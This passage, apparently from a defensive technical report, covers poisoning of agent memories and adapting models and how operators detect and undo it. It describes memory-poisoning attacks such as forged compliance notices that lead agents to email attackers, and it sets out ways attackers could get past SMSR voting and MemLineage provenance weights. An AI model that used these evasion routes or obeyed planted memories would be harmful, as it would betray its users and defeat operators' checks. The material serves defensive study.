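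Partitions can also separate agents. An agent that reads incoming mail might write to one store, while an agent that makes payments reads only from another. Poisoned entries in the first store then can't reach the payment agent unless something copies them across. Some data often has to be copied, because invoices arrive by email, so the copying step needs its own inspection. OWASP favours such access limits partly because they reduce the damage even when nobody can tell which entry is poisoned.

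### Checks at retrieval and the SMSR guarantee

A filter can catch poisoned text only if it examines that text. Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 5,040 runs. Two of the defences examined only the user's request, so they never processed the forged compliance notice, which came from the document store. Two others checked the retrieved documents with small classifiers or a small language model, but let the notice through. In a separate test, three frontier models used as judges flagged it.

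SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) adds to the cryptographic tags a second defence that tries to limit the influence of any single memory. In the standard setting, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, picks five at random and answers the question from those five. It does this five times. A language model acting as judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns the first answer with the most common label.

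If $t$ of the $m$ retrieved entries are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $k$ contains no poison is

$$p=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With one poisoned entry among 20, $p$ is 0.75, so each sample has a 25% chance of containing the poison. Assume the worst, that every such sample produces the attacker's answer. The chance that at least three of the five answers are malicious is then

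$$\delta=\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{5-i}\approx0.104$$

| Poisoned entries retrieved | Chance that one sample contains poison | Claimed upper limit with 20 entries | Entries needed to bring the limit to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

The guarantee is that the attacker's answer wins the vote with probability at most $\delta$. It holds only if the operator knows the largest number of poisoned entries among those retrieved, the samples are random and independent, and the judge labels the answers correctly. To rule out intruders as well, the key must stay secret and every write must go through the signing server.

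The proof also has a gap because it counts a result as malicious only when at least three of the five answers are malicious, while the system returns the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one labelled "neither" produce a tie, and the published procedure doesn't say how to break it. With one poisoned entry among 20, at least two of the five samples contain poison 36.7% of the time. With seven answers, three malicious ones can win outright if the other four split evenly. An operator could prevent both problems by refusing to answer unless one label has more than half the votes.

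The attacker can also exceed the assumed number of poisoned entries. Sharma suggests limiting writes per user and rejecting near-duplicates, but an attacker could get around both by using several accounts and varying the wording. Copies of the poison left by the agent's own sessions also add to the number. Like the median in MedBN, the protection depends on the poison remaining a small enough minority.

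The judge is a harder problem. Each test scenario came with a correct answer and a malicious one, but a company that asks its assistant for the current expense limit has no such answers to give the judge. Without the correct limit, the judge can't tell a false figure from a true one. If it labels every plausible answer correct, the system returns the first one, which has a 25% chance of coming from a sample that contains the poison. A judge that had the correct limit could reject the false figure without a vote.

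Random sampling treats a lone true memory like a lone false one. If only one of the 20 entries holds the answer, it appears in at least three of the five samples only 10.4% of the time. A colleague's real new address would usually be outvoted if it was mentioned only once, so the method suits facts that several entries support. In Sharma's tests, correct answers to harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, which suggests that few of those questions depended on a single entry. If the 80 trials were split evenly among the four configurations, the difference is one question.

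With one planted entry and 20 legitimate ones, the attack succeeded against SMSR in 8.0% of 450 trials. With ten legitimate entries, one planted entry succeeded 37.8% of the time and three succeeded 92.7% of the time. When the agent wrote the poisoned entry after an ordinary query, SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials. A rival method, A-MemGuard, did slightly better in the 20-entry test, at 3.8%, but offers no guarantee. It compares the model's answer based on memory with its answer without memory, and uses the latter if they differ. If the model knows nothing about a company, this probably discards many true memories about it.

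SMSR needs ten model calls for each question instead of one. The trial runs also must not be able to take actions, because an agent that can send email while preparing one of the five answers may cause harm before the vote.

### Using an item's origin to limit what it can authorise

The record of where a memory came from is easy to lose. When an agent summarises a supplier's document and saves the summary, the new entry lists the agent as its author. A system that checks only signatures will accept the entry even if the supplier's document was malicious. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a way to link everything derived from the document back to it.

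Each MemLineage entry carries a signature, a trust level and a list of its parents, the stored items that the agent was using when it wrote the entry. Levels run from 0 for the user's own statements to 3 for outside material, so a higher number means less trust. Each parent $p$ of an entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text. The entry's level is

$$\text{trust}(c)=\max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\text{trust}(p)$$

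where $\tau$ is a threshold. One strong outside parent is enough to mark the new entry as untrusted, however many trusted parents it has.

The agent may still use an untrusted entry to answer questions. The restriction applies when the agent tries to take a sensitive action, such as sending email, moving money or running code. The operator specifies which sources may supply each important detail of the action. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill or a fresh request by the user, but not from a note in an outside document. If the agent proposes the attacker's account and a trusted bill lists the correct one, the system can substitute the correct account and continue.

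This precision keeps the agent more useful than a blanket rule does. In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a rule that refused every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was present let the agent complete none of the intended actions. MemLineage let it complete nine and blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

Ouyang and Hou's main tests used a scripted simulation with three kinds of attack. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and MemLineage stopped all three. Because the simulation always gives the same result, the tests confirm that the rules work as designed but don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. In a trial with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without MemLineage and in none with it. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

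MemLineage also comes with a theorem. If every link between an untrusted source and a later entry has a weight above $\tau$, the later entry is untrusted too. The result depends entirely on the weights, and the researchers describe several ways for a knowledgeable attacker to get around it:

- If the system fails to record the outside document as a parent, the entry counts as trusted.
- If trusted material dominates the text, the outside parent's weight may fall below the threshold. With $\tau=0.3$, a weight of 0.2 was low enough for the attack to work.
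- A long chain of summaries can lose the label. In one simulation, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step. At the fifth step it was about 0.22, below the same threshold.

An operator can avoid the second and third problems by giving full weight to everything the agent was reading. But then one web page in the agent's context makes every note it writes at that time untrusted, including notes unrelated to the page. For the first problem, the researchers propose refusing any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent. That also blocks a reminder the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

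Some attacks don't need a sensitive action. For example, a planted instruction to recommend a certain company changes only the assistant's answers, where MemLineage deliberately allows untrusted memories. MemLineage also treats users' own prompts as trusted, so one malicious user of a shared assistant could plant a MINJA record whose origin counts as trusted. Stopping that attacker would require separate partitions.

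The software that carries out actions has to enforce any limits on them. Leong tested a set of rules in the system prompt, including one never to send email to an address that the user hadn't supplied in the current session. The rules failed on seven of the nine models, because those models followed the stored compliance rule instead. Removing the tool that reads memories stopped the attack on eight of the nine. But in further tests on three hosted models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, the attack still worked through the document store in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs, as it had with GPT-5.1. Checking the recipient when an email is sent would apply to attacks through either the memory tool or the document store.

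## Testing, monitoring and restoring a system that changes in use

Some poison will get past these controls, so an operator also needs to notice when a system has changed for the worse and know how to restore it. A test before release can't detect such a change because it measures only the starting state, $s_0$. The customer who sends the ten-thousandth input gets an answer from $s_{10{,}000}$, a state that didn't exist when the developers ran their test.

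An agent's behaviour can change during use even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work on many independent tasks over weeks or months. It warns that memories from harmless early tasks can affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones, and argues that testing such an agent at a single point in time can't establish whether it is safe. Anyone testing for poisoning therefore has to separate the attacker's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

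### A before-and-after test

A test that does this has five steps:

1. Save the complete state. For a model, this includes the weights, running averages, thresholds and any momentum left over from training. For an agent, it includes the memory store and its search index.
2. Measure the system on two fixed sets of examples, one of ordinary requests and one of requests that the attack is meant to affect.
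3. Send a controlled stream of honest and poisoned inputs in a known order.
4. Measure the same two sets again.
5. Continue with honest inputs only, and repeat the measurements at intervals to see how far the system recovers.

Testers have to take the measurements on a copy of the system or with updates switched off. Otherwise the system learns from the test examples too.

The tester then returns to the saved state and runs the whole test again with honest inputs in place of the poisoned ones. Here is an invented result for a classifier:

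| | Accuracy, poisoned run | Accuracy, clean run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| After the stream | 78% | 84% | 6 points |
| After 500 more honest inputs | 83% | 84.5% | 1.5 points |

The classifier's score falls by two points during the poisoned run. The attack's full effect is a loss of six points, because the classifier would have improved by four without it. After 500 more inputs, a quarter of that loss remains, although the poisoned classifier seems to have recovered because it does better than it did at the start.

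In their tests of GhostWriter, Torres and colleagues used the save-and-restore step to reset the assistant's memory to the same clean working week before each attack, so that poison left by one attack couldn't influence the next. Tests of agents also need many repetitions because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs with no successful attacks.

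A tester can also compare snapshots of an agent's memory from before and after an attack session. Yang and colleagues did this to identify the entries that first contained poison, which let them tell the original poison from copies that the agent wrote later. An operator who searches only for the original entry would miss those copies.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for runtime model poisoning (AITG-MOD-02) and robustness to new data (AITG-MOD-06). For a system that learns in use, it makes sense to study the two together, because comparing a clean run with a poisoned one separates the attacker's effect from that of new data. None of the guide's 32 tests has agent memory in its title. A team that reports passing AITG-MOD-02 should state whether it saved the system's state, ran a clean comparison and measured recovery, because a pass without these steps is little evidence about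 lasting damage. It should also describe the attack it tested, since OWASP's AI Exchange uses almost the same name for an attack in which an intruder overwrites a model's parameters.

### Why average accuracy can hide an attack

If an attack makes a classifier that is right 95% of the time misread every image of one class, and that class makes up 1% of the traffic, average accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. In a random sample of 1,000 images, the expected number of mistakes rises from 50 to about 60, but chance alone often moves the count by seven. In a sample of 100 images from the affected class, mistakes would rise from about 5 to 100.

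An operator can keep a sample like this for every class, or for every kind of request that could do serious harm. Backdoors are harder to monitor because the trigger could be almost any pattern or phrase. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the trigger and can include it in the examples, but the operator of a live system doesn't know what it is, so a good score on the operator's examples doesn't rule out a backdoor.

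Waiting for the trigger to turn up by chance is also unreliable. If it appears in 1% of sessions, a test that follows the agent for 20 sessions has only an 18% chance of including it.

### Changes that are slow or delayed

Slow changes can escape a check that compares each state only with the one before. For example, an attacker might get an agent that remembers a spending limit of $100 to raise the limit by 10% each week. Each change looks routine, but after 24 weeks the limit is $985. A comparison with a reference state saved at the start would show the nearly tenfold increase.

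An alarm set at a fixed error rate can miss a small, lasting rise in errors. Suppose a system normally makes mistakes on 5% of inputs and the alarm goes off at 8%. A rise to 6% never triggers it. The operator could instead keep a running total, adding each day's excess over 5.5% and subtracting any shortfall, but never letting the total go below zero. At an error rate of 6%, the total grows by half a point a day and reaches an alarm level of four points on the eighth day. This method requires correct answers, which many adapting systems don't have while in use. Their operators can run it on a fixed set of trusted examples instead.

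When an alarm shows that a system has got worse, operators can look for the cause by running a frozen copy on the same traffic. If both get worse, the conditions have probably changed. If only the adapting system gets worse, its updates are the cause, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was attacked. For example, the adaptation method TENT ended up less accurate than a frozen model on CIFAR-100-C even without an attack.

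Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague who teaches at the University of Regina studied delayed attacks by examining 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps involving an agent with a memory. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the colleague lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checking one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering, because the harm became visible only later in the sequence.

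Some attacks also looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before, and then took effect. A tester who stopped when the agent's behaviour seemed to improve would therefore wrongly record that the defence had worked. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, says the study appeared in IEEE Access and notes that simulated attacks don't show how common real ones are. Neither account gives detection rates for the four attack types or says how often checking the whole sequence would flag harmless behaviour. The study supports longer tests, but these accounts don't show how many more attacks operators would catch by running them.

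### What logs can reveal

An agent that reads its memory by calling a search tool leaves a record of each search. If a poisoned entry in that memory later makes the agent send data to an attacker, the log has to contain a memory search from before the data was sent. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that this holds only when the agent itself starts the search. Software that inserts memories automatically, such as Hermes, leaves no such tool call, although a developer can make it log the insertion.

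A complete log isn't enough to identify an attack, because an agent may also search its memory before sending a legitimate email. The paper's subtitle refers to a "falsified standalone detector". The log is more useful to an investigator who already suspects an attack and needs to know which memories the agent had read.

Another option is to check the retrieved memories before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that a monitor of this kind had high recall, meaning it caught a large share of the risky cases. Recall doesn't measure false alarms. Their study also concerned memories that had built up without an attacker, so entries designed to look ordinary might evade the monitor more often.

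An investigator also has to find out which part of the system changed. A company whose agent recommends a fraudulent supplier may blame the model and retrain it, which leaves any poison in the agent's memory. The investigator can run the same request twice, once with the original weights and the current memory, and once with the current weights and an earlier copy of the memory. If only the first run produces the bad recommendation, the fault is in the memory. If only the second does, the fault is in the weights. If neither does, the current weights and memory may cause harm only in combination.

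### Resetting the weights

The easiest way to remove poison from weights is to restore an earlier copy. *RDumb* (2023) resets an adapting model to its initial weights at regular intervals, which works even if nobody detects an attack. Poison in the weights lasts at most until the next reset, and an attack that needs many inputs has to fit them all into one interval. For example, against the fixed-weight detector with 100 stored points, an attacker needed 300 poisoned points to move the centre by three radii. With a reset every 200 inputs, an attacker who supplied all the traffic could move it by at most two radii.

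A reset also erases what the model learned from honest inputs. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that RDumb's accuracy drops significantly right after each reset. Suppose adaptation steadily reduces a model's error rate from 40% to 20% over 100 inputs. Each reset then causes about ten extra mistakes. Resetting every 1,000 inputs raises the average error rate by about one percentage point, and resetting every 200 inputs raises it by about five.

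The same paper argues that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. It presents a competing method that it says performs about as well as RDumb and doesn't require choosing an interval. RDumb's experiments used only common image corruptions, so they don't measure how well resets limit an attacker. An attacker who knows the schedule could strike just after a reset and benefit until the next one.

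The operator also has to choose a copy saved before the poisoning. If poison arrived last week, restoring yesterday's copy brings it back. Keeping several dated copies avoids this, provided that nobody has tampered with them. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment and at each update. An adapting model's weights will soon stop matching that fingerprint, but a saved copy of the approved weights should still match it when the operator restores it.

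### Restoring the weights a little at a time

An operator can avoid sudden drops in accuracy by mixing a small share of the original weights back in at every update. Let $d$ be the distance between the current and original weights in some direction, $m$ the share restored and $g$ the push from each new update. Then

$$d_{t+1}=(1-m)\,d_t+g$$

If every push is the same, the distance levels off at $g/m$. With $m=0.01$, the distance stays within 100 pushes however long the attacker continues. Without restoration, 1,000 updates would produce a distance of 1,000 pushes.

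Restoration also limits useful changes. If the model needs to move 150 pushes to cope with fog, it will stop at 100 and stay only partly adapted while the fog lasts. Restoration then undoes the change after the fog clears, which is helpful unless the fog returns often. An attacker whose inputs cause larger pushes can move the model further before the distance levels off, so an operator also has to limit the size of each update. In tests by Su and colleagues, random restoration alone reduced the damage to TENT but left the error rate well above its level without an attack.

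### Testing an update before accepting it

An operator can reject a bad update instead of undoing it later. The system calculates the new weights, tests them on a trusted set of labelled examples, and keeps the old weights if the new ones do noticeably worse. RONI, the spam-filter defence, applies this idea to individual messages.

Each updated model should be compared with a fixed reference as well as with the previous weights. If the only rule is that an update may lower the score by up to 0.2 percentage points, an attacker can lower it by 0.1 points a hundred times, and the model loses ten points without any update being rejected. If the total drop from the fixed reference is also limited to one point, the system rejects these updates after the tenth.

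This protection depends on how closely the trusted examples resemble current inputs. For example, a camera's trusted set might contain only clear photographs while its model adapts to fog. Cong and colleagues found that adapting to one kind of corruption sometimes lowered accuracy on another, so the rule could reject updates the camera needs. Adding foggy photographs would help, but an operator who can get labeled examples of every new condition has less need to adapt the model without labels.

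The test can also take a lot of computing time. If the system processes images in batches of 200 and tests every update on 1,000 trusted images, it processes five times as many images for testing as for normal traffic. Testing once every ten batches reduces this to half as many, but a poisoned model may then process up to ten batches before the operator notices. As with RONI, the test can't detect an attack on inputs unlike any in the trusted set.

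### Deleting a memory and everything that came from it

With stored memories, the operator first has to find the harmful one. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in an agent's behaviour. The most direct way is to repeat a request, leaving out a different memory each time. Ten retrieved memories require ten repetitions, or 200 if the investigator runs each version 20 times to allow for random variation.

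Leaving out one memory at a time works when an attacker has divided the poison among three entries and the agent needs all three, because removing any of them stops the harm. It fails when the memory contains two copies of the poison and either is sufficient, because the remaining copy still causes the harm whichever one the investigator removes. Testing every combination of ten memories would identify the poisoned entries in both cases, but it requires 1,024 versions of the request.

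Deleting a harmful entry may not remove its effects. Suppose an email leads an assistant to save a false note giving a new bank account number for a supplier. At the end of the month, the assistant includes the number in a summary of its supplier notes. It also turns a successful payment into a skill that includes the number, and the company later trains a new model on completed payments. Deleting the note leaves the false number in the summary and the skill, and perhaps in the new model's weights.

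An operator who has recorded where each entry came from can find the summary and the skill. Deleting the summary would also remove its true facts about other suppliers, so it is better to rewrite it from the remaining notes. That isn't possible if the system deleted those notes after summarising them, as some systems do to save space.

A more thorough method is to restore the memory from before the email arrived and replay the log without the email. The agent processes the later sessions again and builds new summaries and skills without the false note. During the replay, the operator has to supply the old tool results from the log, because an agent with working tools might pay every invoice again. The operator also has to remove the false account number wherever it appears in those results.

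The replay can't fully recreate what would have happened without the attack. A user may have written "pay them the same way as last time" after a payment to the false account, and that request means something different when the earlier payment is missing from the replay. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so the agent may fail to save something useful that it saved the first time. Replay also requires a complete log, which for a personal assistant means storing the user's private conversations for longer.

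Some numerical states don't need a replay. In the running average that gives each new value a weight of one tenth, a false reading of 150 instead of 100 still adds 1.74 after ten further inputs:

$$0.1\times0.9^{10}\times(150-100)\approx1.74$$

If a system keeps an average of its inputs, subtracting a poisoned input's remaining effect gives exactly the average the system would have had without it. This works because later inputs enter the average in the same way whatever its value. But when weights are trained by gradient descent, each gradient depends on the weights at the time, so a poisoned input also changes what the model learns from every honest input after it. To remove the poison exactly, the operator has to start from a copy saved before the attack and repeat the training without the poisoned input.

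### Unlearning after poisoning

Retraining a model can be expensive. Machine unlearning tries to avoid this by altering the trained model to remove the influence of certain data, ideally leaving it as if it had been trained from scratch without that data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes unlearning as a way to clean up after poisoning and restore a model's usefulness.

Researchers first developed unlearning largely for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows which records to remove. Unlearning is harder after an attack because the operator may have found only some of the poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) credits Pawelczyk and colleagues with drawing attention to the difficulties this causes. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that even full retraining can fail, because the new model also learns the trigger from the poison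 that nobody found. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found half, the remaining 250 would equal the number that compromised models of very different sizes in an earlier experiment.

Retraining leaves out only the records that the developer has identified as poisoned. Schoepf and Foster designed a method that tries to remove a trigger when only part of the poison is known. It uses the known records to find and change the parts of the model that respond to the trigger, so in principle it can also undo the effect of records that nobody found. On average it reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD, the older method it is based on.

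*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods in the easier case where the model's owner had identified all the poison. Results still varied significantly with the type of attack and its setting. In one test, the attacker had mislabeled some of the images used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. A method called PGU preserved the model's accuracy when it had to unlearn 2,500 images, but not when it had to unlearn 5,000. After unlearning, a developer should therefore repeat the before-and-after test and include examples of the attack, because a good average score could mean only that the model still works on ordinary inputs.

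These studies concern models that learned from a fixed training set. Continuous learning adds another difficulty because updates made after the attack start from poisoned weights. Restoring a copy from before the attack avoids both problems. The developer needs to know only when the first poisoned record arrived, not which records were poisoned, but the model loses everything it has learned from honest users since then.
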